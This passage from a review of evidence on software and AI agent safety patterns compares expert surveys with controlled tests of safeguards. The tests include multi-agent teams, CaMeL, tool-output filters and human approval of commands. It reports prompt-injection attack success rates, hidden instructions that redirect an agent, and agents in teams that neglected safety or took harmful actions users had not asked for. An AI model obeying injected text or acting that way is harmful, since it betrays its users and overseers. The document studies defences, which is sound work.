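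Researchers can decide what to adjust for by drawing a causal diagram, with an arrow from each cause to its effects. A confounder has arrows to both the pattern and the bugs, and researchers should adjust for it. A mediator lies on the path from the pattern to the bugs, and adjusting for it removes part of the effect under study. File size may be a confounder if a long list of requirements leads developers both to write a big file and to use a pattern in it. It may also be a mediator, if the pattern itself adds the extra lines.

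Schulte, Fraser and Herbold (2026) apply this method to software testing in *Causal Inference for the Effect of Code Coverage on Bug Introduction*. Code coverage is the share of a program's lines that its tests run. They are testing whether higher coverage prevents bugs. They published their diagram and analysis plan before they had results, which stops them from choosing whichever model gives the most favorable results. In their diagram, the complexity of a change affects both coverage and bugs, because complex changes are harder to test and easier to get wrong.

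The planned study covers 20 JavaScript and TypeScript projects. For each change, the researchers will estimate how likely its level of coverage was, given factors such as its complexity and its author's experience. They will use these estimates to make changes with high and low coverage more comparable, and combine this adjustment with an ordinary model of how bugs arise, so that the result can still be right if one of the two models is wrong.

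The method depends on the arrows in the diagram. Schulte and colleagues assume, for example, that a developer's experience affects coverage only through the complexity of the change and how others review it. Someone who thinks that experienced developers simply write more tests can object to that assumption. Such assumptions are harder to spot in an ordinary regression. But if nobody recorded how difficult a problem was, drawing an arrow from it won't let anyone adjust for it.

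### Following the same code over time

One way to deal with missing measurements is to compare versions of the same code. A class usually keeps the same task after someone tidies up its design, so the difficulty of the task stays roughly the same. Palomba and colleagues compared releases in which a class had a smell with releases in which the same class did not.

The median number of changes to a class was 46 while it was a God Class and 12 while it was not. Bug fixes differed much less. For most of the 13 smells, the researchers saw no strong difference in bug fixes between the periods with and without the smell. Feature Envy was the clearest exception, with about eight times as many bug fixes while the smell was present. Palomba and colleagues conclude that smells often do not directly cause faults but tend to occur in the same classes. This conclusion deserves more weight than the ratio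 of nine bug fixes to three because it comes from comparing each class with itself over time.

But other things change over time as well. Developers may remove a smell just as a program matures and its bugs become rarer. A control group of similar classes that kept the smell can show how much would have changed anyway. Suppose bug fixes fall from nine to five per class where developers removed the smell, and from eight to six where they left it alone. The estimated effect of removal is

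(5 − 9) − (6 − 8) = −2

Without the control group, the removal would have appeared to reduce bug fixes by four per class. Comparing the groups assumes that both would have changed by the same amount without the removal. This assumption fails if developers clean up classes right after a period with unusually many bugs, since the number of bugs would probably have dropped anyway. Researchers can check for this by seeing whether bug fixes in the two groups followed parallel trends over several earlier releases.

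Palomba and colleagues describe a 2015 study by Gatrell and Counsell that came close to this design. Gatrell and Counsell followed a commercial C# program for a year, noted which classes developers restructured during the first four months, and compared them with classes that nobody had restructured. In the following four months, the restructured classes needed fewer changes and had fewer faults than before. The result favours restructuring, but it comes from a single program. It also covers every kind of restructuring, whether or not the class had an anti-pattern to begin with.

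## What expert agreement shows

Most safety patterns for agents lack support from experiments or repository studies, which can take years. Expert consensus, in which a large share of people chosen for their knowledge give the same answer, is much quicker to obtain. It is useful for deciding what to test, but it is weak evidence that a safeguard works, because experts seldom see what would have happened without the safeguard.

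### What AI safety experts agree on

The simplest consensus is among a team of authors or reviewers, as with OWASP's list of agent risks. A survey reaches more people. In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) presented 50 statements about what companies trying to build human-level AI should do. They invited 92 experts from such companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. On average, 85% of respondents agreed with each statement. Seven statements, including those on assessing risks before release and letting outsiders audit models, had 98% agreement.

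Such broad agreement hardly helps anyone choose between measures. Schuett and colleagues suspect that the abstract wording of their statements contributed to it, since a respondent could support audits without deciding who should audit what. Respondents also judged what companies should do, not what works. The median respondent spent 11 minutes on at least 30 statements, an average of at most 22 seconds each.

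Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues (2024), in *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, came closer to that question by asking experts whether 27 measures would reduce four kinds of risk, such as disruption of critical sectors. They approached 303 experts, and 76 completed the survey, about six of them from industry. The measure with the most support was reporting safety incidents and sharing security information, which 70% to 91% agreed would be effective, depending on the risk. Risk assessments before release (70% to 86%) and outside audits (62% to 87%) followed.

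But respondents had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies implemented it properly and that a capable regulator supervised them. Between 51% and 84% considered filtering a model's inputs and outputs effective, but these assumptions remove most of the difficulty. Munirathinam's detector, for example, failed completely against an attacker who knew how it worked. An expert can endorse well-implemented filtering without believing that anyone can build a filter that withstands such an attacker.

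In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous ratings, read one another's ratings and reasons, and revise their own over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They counted ratings of who is vulnerable to a risk as consensus if 90% fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale. With a median of 4, a mix of answers from "moderately" to "extremely" vulnerable could therefore count as consensus.

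The experts estimated a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths, within five years if nothing changed, and a 12% chance with "pragmatic and cost-effective" mitigation efforts. The second scenario didn't specify any measures, and Saeri, Graham and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have imagined different ones, so the drop can't be attributed to any particular safeguard.

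None of the three studies checked its ratings against results. Uuk and colleagues call for evidence of results, including data on incident rates and costs. The studies also deal mostly with what AI companies and governments do, and none covers agent designs such as plan-then-execute.

### The argument from consensus

Someone who trusts an expert consensus about a safeguard is relying on an argument like this:

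1. The experts have seen many cases, some with the safeguard and some without it.
2. They reached their judgements independently.
3. They learned how the cases turned out.
4. The next case will resemble the ones they have seen.
5. Therefore, if most of them agree that the safeguard works, it probably does.

Few people have much experience with agents. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. On average, they had been programming for 12 years but had used coding agents for only seven months. Safety specialists may have more experience, but some of the safeguards, such as Munirathinam's Tool-Result Boundary Gate, are very new.

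**Independence.** Suppose *n* experts each estimate how well a safeguard works, all with the same typical error, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *ρ*. Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent experts. With 76 experts and a correlation of 0.5, this comes to about two. Even with a correlation of 0.1 it is only about nine. Nobody knows the real correlation, but there are reasons to think it is well above zero. Schuett's team believe their invitation list was probably biased towards experts they knew, and they held a workshop for the people they had invited. Uuk's team cite the earlier survey as a source for more than half of their 27 measures, and the two teams share a member. That both surveys favoured audits and risk assessments is therefore less impressive than two separate discoveries would be.

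Delphi studies deliberately let experts read each other's reasons. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it also means that agreement in the third round is no longer independent. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) also criticises consensus methods for losing the conditions that experts attach to their answers. With patterns, those conditions may be the most useful part, because "Decorator helps people who already know it" is better advice than any average score.

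Builders are likely to know more about the tasks a safeguard blocks than about the harm it prevents. A team that gives its email assistant a fixed plan soon finds out if the assistant can no longer finish certain jobs, but it may never find out that a stranger's invitation changed the wording of an email. It also never sees how the assistant would have handled the same year's messages without the plan.

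Expert views on safeguards can become outdated because attackers change their methods once a safeguard becomes common, and the models change too. Uuk's respondents answered in August 2024, when the leading models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. Their views on audits may still hold, but their views on filters or training methods probably depend more on the model and the attacker.

### Pattern users and experiments

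Users of software patterns are in a better position, since many have years of experience. For *A survey of experienced user perceptions about software design patterns*, Zhang and Budgen (2013) emailed everyone who had written a paper on patterns that their earlier search had found. They also surveyed colleagues of these writers and members of three mailing lists, and received 206 usable responses in total. More than half had worked with object-oriented programs for over ten years, and 59% had written or rewritten patterns themselves.

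The table compares respondents' opinions with the evidence from experiments and experience reports. The percentages leave out respondents with little or no experience of the pattern.

| Pattern | Rated useful or very useful | Times named among a respondent's three most useful | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observer | 94% | 59 | Few problems in the mapping study; the two main maintenance experiments disagree |
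| Composite | 92% | 48 | Few problems for people who understand recursion |
| Abstract Factory | 91% | 34 | Mostly equivalent to a simpler design |
| Decorator | 86% | Fewer than 30 | Better than a simpler design for people with some prior knowledge |
| Visitor | 84% | 31 | Hard to learn, but may help when used well |

Zhang and Budgen found that the survey results broadly matched the earlier research on Observer and Composite. Findings on Visitor were mixed in both, and 12 survey respondents named it among the least useful patterns. This agreement is encouraging, but the two sources overlap. The earlier research included experience reports, which are also informed opinion, and the people who ran the experiments were among those invited to take the survey.

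Users preferred Abstract Factory to Decorator, but the pooled maintenance experiments favoured Decorator. Both results may be right, because a pattern can help the person who designs a program without helping the person who changes it later. When respondents explained where they had used their favourite patterns, they mentioned development 394 times and maintenance only 40 times.

As Budgen points out, people who write about patterns probably like them, so their reservations deserve extra weight. Several of these reservations were about Singleton. One developer called it "more an anti-pattern", and even Erich Gamma, one of the Gang of Four, has said he would drop it.

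Practitioners reported more drawbacks in a smaller survey. For *An Empirical Study of Design Patterns and Software Quality*, Khomh and Guéhéneuc (2008) selected 20 engineers with long experience of patterns and asked how each of the 23 patterns would affect ten qualities of a hypothetical system. Everyone who rated Abstract Factory's effect on extensibility said it would make the system easier to extend, but only 38% said it would make the code easier to understand, and 31% said harder. Ninety percent said Flyweight, which saves memory by sharing objects, would make the code harder to understand.

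This is evidence that experienced users have reservations about the belief that patterns improve quality, though Khomh and Guéhéneuc call it concrete evidence against the belief itself. Nobody measured how long the engineers took to understand code, and about ten people answered the question on Flyweight. The statistical test also grouped "no effect" with "negative", so a minus sign in the results doesn't necessarily mean harm. Still, the engineers were probably in a good position to notice confusing code. A benefit can be harder to notice. The student teams who designed a bank preferred working with security patterns, even though the patterns brought no detectable gain in security.

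### Perceived and measured speed

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) describes a METR trial that tested how well experienced developers could judge AI's effect on their own work. The trial recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI.

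For a task that would take 100 minutes without AI, the average results amount to the following:

| | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Developers' forecast | 76 |
| Developers' estimate after the study | 80 |
| Forecast by 34 economics experts | 61 |
| Forecast by 54 machine learning experts | 62 |
| Measured | 119 |

The two groups of outside experts had detailed information about the study and were paid for accuracy. Their predictions were almost identical, but further from the result than the developers' predictions.

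The developers' forecasts of how long individual tasks would take had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times. Becker and colleagues conclude that the developers judged the relative length of tasks well but were wrong about whether AI sped them up or slowed them down. A likely reason is that a developer learns how long a task takes by finishing it, but never does the same task both with and without AI. The builder of a safeguarded agent likewise doesn't see how the same task would have gone without the safeguards.

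The trial relied on times the developers reported themselves, and they knew their large projects unusually well. The 95% confidence interval for the slowdown is also wide, from 2% to 39%, and AI tools have improved a great deal since then. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second experiment with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks with AI took 18% less time for the returning developers and 4% less for the new ones, although both confidence intervals include zero. METR believes the real gain was probably larger, because some developers refused to take part if they had to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those asked had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it.

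The earlier forecasts were about the earlier tools, so these later figures don't make them any more accurate. The figures do show that a measurement can go out of date within a year, and that a popular tool can become hard to test because people don't want to be in the group without it.

People may still overestimate their gains. In METR's survey of technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question's wording. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents reported gains of tenfold or more on at least two questions about value. METR could inspect public work from two of them and judged that both had overstated the change.

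### When expert judgement is reliable

Research on expert intuition, notably by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, suggests that it is trustworthy mainly when the situation is regular enough to learn from and the expert has had long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Estimating how long a task will take in a familiar program comes close to meeting both conditions. So does judging whether a safeguard makes an assistant slow or irritating, at least for someone who has built several. Judging whether the safeguard prevents attacks usually meets neither, because attackers adapt and successful attacks can go unnoticed. People who regularly attack agents in controlled tests are a partial exception, since they see immediately whether an attack got through.

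Even so, a builder can't ignore expert opinion. Software engineering is a much older field than AI agents, and it still relies heavily on such opinion. In *What support do systematic reviews provide for evidence-informed teaching about software engineering*, Budgen, Brereton and colleagues examined 276 reviews of research published up to 2015 and found only 49 with practical findings or recommendations that the data clearly supported.

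Surveying experts is also quick. Schuett's team collected their answers in under two weeks, while a trial like METR's needs months of paid work. Experts can also consider dangers that are too rare or too severe to study by experiment, such as an agent helping to build a weapon. In those cases their judgement may be the best guide available, and waiting for better evidence has risks too.

Expert opinion can also show which patterns to test first. A pattern that most experts recommend and many teams are about to adopt is a good candidate, because a mistaken consensus about it would do the most damage. Experts' comments may be more useful than their scores. Some of Uuk's respondents warned that companies' own risk assessments would lean towards release. A researcher could check this by comparing those assessments with outside assessments of the same models. Experts could also predict the result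 of each test beforehand, as they did in METR's trial. After comparing predictions with results across a few dozen tests, builders would know how far to trust experts on untested safeguards.

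## Tests of safety patterns in AI agents

Controlled comparisons, nearly all published in 2026, have tested a few safeguards for AI agents. They cover teams of agents, designs that keep untrusted text away from an agent's plan, filters on tool output, and requests for human approval. Tests with an attacker usually measure the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

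### Teams of agents

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether a team of AI agents behaves as safely as a single agent running on the same model. It compared single agents with teams of nine on two programming tasks, using five of Anthropic's Claude models and about 30 runs for each combination of model and design. In each team, a manager agent divided the work into eight parts and gave each part to a different coding agent.

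One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27 people, which costs an average of $1,445 per patient even if everyone else is discharged. The agents had to compromise, and the safety score was the share of sepsis cases the program caught.

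The other task was to recommend 50 of 90 news articles. Half of the 90 were misinformation, which tended to attract the most readers. Here the safety score was the share of recommended articles that were not misinformation.

The table shows, in percentage points, how much each design raised the safety score compared with the ordinary team. The sepsis result comes first and the news result second.

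| Model | Single agent | Group chat | Safety document | Safety lead | Document and lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 60 / 3 | 54 / 3 | 54 / −4 | 79 / 5 | 84 / 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 / 17 | 16 / 9 | 16 / 9 | 23 / 7 | 29 / 15 |
| Opus 4.6 | 35 / 12 | −3 / 2 | 7 / 0 | 38 / 7 | 36 / 4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 / 14 | 0 / 9 | 5 / 9 | 16 / 0 | 19 / 12 |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 / 15 | 6 / −1 | 11 / 9 | −1 / −6 | 11 / 10 |

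Single agents did better than ordinary teams in every case, but the gap varied greatly. For Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the gap was the largest on the sepsis task and the smallest on the news task. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

The safety lead was one of the eight coding agents. It was responsible for the safety of the finished program and was allowed to change any agent's code. The manager wrote the safety document, a set of requirements for the whole system, before dividing up the work. Together, the safety lead and the document raised every model's score on both tasks.

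Each was less dependable alone. Averaged over the five models, the safety lead raised the score by 26 points on the sepsis task but by only 1.5 on the news task, and the smaller gain could be due to chance. The document raised the average score by 15 points on the sepsis task and 5 on the news task. Group chat beat the safety lead on the news task, with a statistically significant average gain of 4 points, but it did not raise the scores of Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 on the sepsis task.

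Mutual critique did not reliably help either. Srinivasan and colleagues had either extra agents, fellow coders or the manager approve each piece of work, and in some runs asked the reviewers to look specifically for safety problems. Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for the safety of the whole system also wasn't enough on the sepsis task.

The researchers attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Agents in teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the difference between single agents and teams, and for 76% of the safety lead's benefit. They accounted for 6% of the document's benefit, so the document probably worked by making the agents more cautious.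 On the news task, the same behaviours accounted for 16% of the gap between single agents and teams.

This explanation is less certain than the effects themselves. The researchers controlled which design each run used, but not whether the agents tested their work. They also used a language model to identify the behaviours from transcripts. It had to support each finding with a quotation, but they had told it how the run ended, which could have influenced its judgement.

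The gains in safety also cost money. A program that treats every patient would score 100% for safety but cost $4,000 per patient. The safety scores therefore show that some teams chose a more cautious balance between safety and cost, but not that they wrote better programs.

Srinivasan and colleagues also tested teams that wrote consulting proposals, some for ethically dubious clients. With Opus 4.1, adding an independent ethics lead raised the team's ethics score above a single agent's, and also adding a safety document raised it further. Before these additions, the gap between the team and the single agent was smaller for most of the other models. All of this evidence comes from one research group, which proposed the measures and tested only Claude models.

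### Agents that work for different people

Agents can also get in one another's way when each serves a different user. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared teams of such agents with a coordinator, a single agent that serves everyone. The study used up to five models from three companies in 77 scenarios, usually running each design 20 times per scenario. Its main measure was how well the group's work turned out. This is closer to task success than to harm, although some scenarios involved urgent patients or a person who had to eat early because of medication.

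Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In one, where researchers' agents shared a limited computing budget, Opus 5 teams achieved 30% of the best possible result and the coordinator achieved 64%. Adding a lead agent improved the Claude teams at every size. With an instruction to rank jobs by value, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

The next table shows the measures that Paliskara and colleagues tried in the other settings. The first number in each cell is the result for the ordinary team, and the second is the result with the measure in place.

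| Setting | Change | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code before a deadline, share of best possible value | A lead, a stated order of priority and an instruction to drop the last item | 81% → 97% | 78% → 97% |
| Fitting urgent patients into a full clinic, share handled successfully | Stricter rules for booking and acting on information | 70.5% → 95.3% | 65.3% → 91.8% |
| Group orders and bookings, share of earlier failures put right | Only a lead may check out | 45.5% → 47.4% | 30.3% → 29.4% |
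| Group orders and bookings, share of earlier failures put right | Software blocks checkout until the agent has read its messages | 45.5% → 73.1% | 30.3% → 62.3% |

For group orders, Paliskara and colleagues reran runs in which the team had ignored a user's request. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 47.4% of reruns with a lead, only slightly more than the 45.5% in reruns with no change.

A lead probably failed here because it didn't address the cause. Other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often checked out before the message reached it. Requiring agents to read their messages before checking out addressed that cause.

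The lead wasn't essential for merging code either, since Opus 5 agents did about as well without one once they knew the order of priority. That test also had only five runs per scenario. In the clinic, teams with stricter rules did better than the coordinator, but the coordinator apparently worked without those rules. Opus 5 teams in the clinic did better without direct messages (81.0%) than with them (69.5%), so more communication did not always help.

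*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier study that used older models. Six experts classified failures in seven systems on more than 200 tasks, and the resulting classification is called MAST. The researchers then changed the agents' instructions and how the agents worked together in two of the systems, AG2 and ChatDev. Task success improved somewhat, but many failures remained. The study is useful history for anyone designing a team of agents, but it isn't evidence about harm because it measured only task success.

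### Keeping untrusted text away from the plan

CaMeL is the best-tested design for separating an agent's plan from untrusted text. It combines the dual LLM pattern with what Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call code-then-execute. In the dual LLM pattern, only a model without tools reads untrusted text. Code-then-execute is a version of plan-then-execute in which the plan is a program. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from and can block a tool call that breaks a security rule.

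*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) compared CaMeL with other defences on newly written attacks. Attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% of the time with CaMeL, but the agent with CaMeL completed only 27.5% of its tasks. All the success rates are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests about 40 cases. If so, seven attacks succeeded without a defence and one with CaMeL, a difference that could be due to chance (*p* ≈ 0.06). On older cases, no attack succeeded against any agent, even without a defence, so those cases couldn't distinguish between defences.

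Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran a much larger test. They adapted AgentDojo, a collection of tasks for testing whether agents resist prompt injection. It has 97 ordinary tasks and 35 attacker's goals, divided among office work, banking, Slack messages and travel. Pairing every task with every goal in the same area gives

40 × 14 + 16 × 9 + 21 × 5 + 20 × 7 = 949

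attack cases. The researchers divided the tools among several agents and ran all 949 cases on five models, with and without CaMeL.

| Model | Attack success without CaMeL | Attack success with CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% |

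Nearly all the average benefit comes from GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, so the test can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that this result doesn't mean GPT-5.5 would resist stronger attacks. They also tested their own extension, multi-CaMeL, which keeps instructions and untrusted data apart when one agent passes work to another, and no attack succeeded against it.

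The researchers also tested how the defences affected task completion on 112 professional tasks from another collection, AssetOpsBench. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The extension lowered it by about three more points on average. Completion of ordinary AgentDojo tasks also fell substantially. This result is less favourable than Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' forecast that a fixed plan would only slightly reduce performance on email and calendar work, but the test covered more than email, and the loss was smaller for the strongest models.

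One member of the team also helped to develop CaMeL, so independent tests are important. *INFUSE* (2026) reports an independent test with five models and 200 matched cases for each design. Neither a CaMeL-style control nor Progent, which restricts an agent to the tool calls its task requires, measurably improved security. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, attacks succeeded more often with Progent (27.1%) than without it (6.5%). Progent also cut the number of completed tasks by 64% to 75% on three of the four models for which the researchers recorded task completion.

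The researchers built their own adaptations of both controls and limit their conclusions to those versions. Their result suggests that a team can't count on the published benefit if it builds its own version, though the result doesn't refute the larger test of CaMeL.

CaMeL also needs a model that can write a working program. In example runs from *CapLite* (2026), which proposes a rival defence for small models, CaMeL called Qwen3-1.7B 30 times without running any tools, and Granite-4.2-8B returned no program.

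The extra model calls also cost money. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, adding CaMeL raised the models' output from about 13,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 456,000. The paid models cost $5.40 for the whole evaluation with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, a defence that labels data by how much the agent may trust it.

### Plans that only guide the agent

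Some agents write a plan but remain free to depart from it. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) compares them with agents that decide each step as they go. The researchers tested four models, each with 500 attack cases per design. On average, attacks still succeeded 79.05% of the time with a plan, compared with 90.55% without one. Planning didn't lower the rate for DeepSeek-v3.

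How strictly software enforces an agent's plan also affects how well the agent does ordinary tasks. *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) found that showing an agent its plan improved results only slightly, while building the plan's structure into the software improved them much more. DeepSeek-V4 succeeded at 48.0% of simulated household tasks when it only saw the plan and 91.8% with the best built-in structure. These tests had no attacker, but they are another reason to ask how a product described as using a planning pattern enforces its plans.

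### Filters on tool output

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a firewall that filters tool output. A second model compares the output with the user's task and removes instructions that don't belong.

On the new cases in *The Devil is in the Context*, the filters DeBERTa and PromptArmor each lowered the attack success rate from 17.5% to 7.5%. DeBERTa is a small trained classifier, while PromptArmor asks a language model to find and remove injected text. The agent completed 90% of its tasks with PromptArmor and 40% with DeBERTa. PromptArmor looks much better than CaMeL when attack success and task completion are considered together, but the experiment is too small to rank their security. If there were only 40 cases, three attacks got past PromptArmor and one got past CaMeL.

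*ActGuard* (2026) includes a larger comparison on AgentDyn, a collection of tasks involving daily life, GitHub and shopping. Its percentages are based on 560 attack cases and 60 tasks without an attack. All the agents used GPT-4o-mini, an old and fairly weak model.

| Defence | What it does | Attack success | Tasks completed without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 51.1% | 46.7% |
| ProtectAI | Detects injected text | 1.4% | 1.7% |
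| PromptGuard2 | Detects injected text | 35.5% | 45.0% |
| Tool filter | Switches off tools the task doesn't seem to need | 5.9% | 6.7% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 48.2% | 36.7% |
| Sandwich | Repeats the user's request after untrusted text | 34.8% | 50.0% |

ProtectAI stopped nearly every attack, but the agent completed only one of the 60 ordinary tasks with it. PromptGuard2 hardly affected tasks without an attack, but when there was an attack, the agent completed 19.6% of the user's tasks with PromptGuard2 and 35.4% without it. Repeating the user's request was the only defence that made attacks succeed less often without apparent loss of useful work, but about a third of attacks still succeeded.

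The tool filter has the model choose which tools it will use, and doesn't inspect output. This kind of defence is a known use of the plan-then-execute pattern. It cut the number of attacks by almost 90%, but it also cut the number of completed tasks by about 86%. A stronger model might choose its tools better, so this result doesn't settle how much the pattern reduces task completion today.

The researchers ran this comparison to promote their own defence, which checks each action before the agent carries it out. They report that on AgentDojo, 0.42% of attacks succeeded against the defence and the agent completed 59.85% of users' tasks while under attack. People who didn't develop the defence need to replicate that result.

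In tests without an agent, Munirathinam ran 8,276 attack texts from three outside collections through a filter that looks for known phrases. The filter caught 55% to 85% of them, depending on the collection. It caught about 92% of attacks that openly told the model to ignore its instructions, but only 35% to 45% of subtler ones.

Another of Munirathinam's detectors, which looks for abrupt changes in writing style, had a perfect F1 score of 1 on artificial examples Munirathinam had created, but a score of 0 on 50 new business documents.

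### Human approval

Many coding agents ask the user before they run a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of these requests. Most commands are probably harmless, and a perfect reviewer would approve those too, so the high approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. When the agent presents a whole plan, however, users reject it 39% of the time.

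A more informative experiment showed 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one approval request partway through a coding session. Only 143 of them, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in the session, but about 5% after testers had seen 50 or more requests. An automatic check that uses a model to evaluate each action blocked 89% of the same commands. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers refused six that it had allowed.

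The testers worked on a practice project and may have taken less care than with their own files. Anthropic also sells the automatic check and did not publish how many harmless commands it blocked in this experiment. But the gap is so large that these problems are unlikely to explain all of it.

The company's data from real use are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those with the automatic check. Users chose their own settings, so the two groups may also have differed in experience or in the work they did.

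Anthropic also commissioned a test with 72 prompt injection scenarios, each run ten times. No attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with the automatic check, but only 0.09% succeeded without it, so the check had almost nothing to prevent. Results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, are more informative about this type of safeguard, because its automatic reviewer cut the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol from 19.03% to 5.83%.

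Other research helps explain why manual approval catches so little. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports about agents and users' files, and finds that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had turned on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the approval request showed a command without making its effects clear. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) likewise warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or pressure to finish work, though interviewing or observing users can't show how much harm better requests would prevent.

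A possible remedy is the Approval Gate, from the catalogue *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026). Fixed rules block dangerous actions and approve low-risk ones, so the user has to judge only the rest. This should reduce fatigue, but researchers would need to test whether users catch more of the harmful actions among the remaining requests.

### The best test for each entry

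The final table lists common catalogue entries and the team measures, with the best test found for each. A dash means no suitable test or measurement was found. Three of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' six patterns have no test of their own: map-reduce; the action-selector, in which the model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results; and context minimisation, which removes the user's request before the model writes its answer.

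| Entry | Best test | Effect on safety | Effect on task success | How widely the result holds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | – | – | – | – |
| Map-reduce | – | – | – | – |
| Context minimisation | – | – | – | – |
| Plan-then-execute | *ActGuard*, tool filter only | Attack success 51.1% → 5.9% | 46.7% → 6.7% | One old model; developers of a rival defence ran the test |
| Dual LLM and code-then-execute | Peters-Gill and colleagues, CaMeL | Attack success 12.9% → 0.2% | Down 21.6 points on separate tasks | No attack success above 0.5% on five models; one researcher helped develop CaMeL; an outside adaptation showed no gain |
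| Least privilege | *INFUSE*, Progent | No measurable gain | Down 64–75% on three of four models | Five models; outside adaptation |
| Filter on tool output | *The Devil is in the Context*, PromptArmor | Attack success 17.5% → 7.5% | 90% completed with the filter | Small test; other filters varied greatly |
| Approval of each action | Anthropic | People caught 13.6% of dangerous commands | – | One vendor's experiment, with 1,053 people |
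| Approval Gate | – | – | – | – |
| Voting among agents | – | – | – | – |
| Agents review one another | Srinivasan and colleagues | No reliable gain | – | Five Claude models, one research group |
| Safety lead | Srinivasan and colleagues | Up 26 points (sepsis), 1.5 (news) | Safety competes with cost or readership | Uneven across five Claude models; tested by the group that proposed it |
| Safety lead and document | Srinivasan and colleagues | Up 32 points (sepsis), 8.5 (news) | Safety competes with cost or readership | Gains on all five Claude models; tested by the group that proposed it |
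| Reading messages before acting | Paliskara and colleagues | – | Failures put right: 45.5% → 73.1% and 30.3% → 62.3% | Two Claude models; tested by the group that proposed it |

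## How to measure whether an agent has become safer

Some researchers who test agent safeguards measure safety by counting successful attacks, while Srinivasan and colleagues counted the sepsis patients a program caught. A measure has construct validity if it rises and falls with what it is meant to represent. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviews 445 articles on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks with a scoring rule. It warns that a high score may be irrelevant or even misleading if the measure lacks construct validity.

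### From a test score to harm

Safety scores are usually at least two steps removed from harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, a review of 210 benchmarks, that researchers first turn an idea such as safety into test scenarios and then turn the model's responses into a number. After either step, the result may no longer reflect harm.

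It helps to distinguish four quantities. Harm is a loss someone suffers, such as money paid to a fraudster. A harmful action is something the agent does that causes harm or easily could. A policy violation breaks a rule the agent's owner set, whether or not anyone suffers. A benchmark score summarises how the agent did on a set of test cases.

Suppose a company's email assistant must ask the user before it writes to an unknown address. Testers send it 100 invitations with hidden instructions to forward invoices to an outsider, and it follows 30 of them. The company then installs a filter that blocks all mail to unknown addresses. But in real use, every serious mistake has involved a known address. For example, the assistant has sent one client's contract to another client and copied false information from an invitation into a message to the boss.

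| Quantity | Measure | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark score | Successful test attacks, out of 100 | 30 | 0 |
| Policy violations | Unconfirmed emails to unknown addresses in a year | 400 | 0 |
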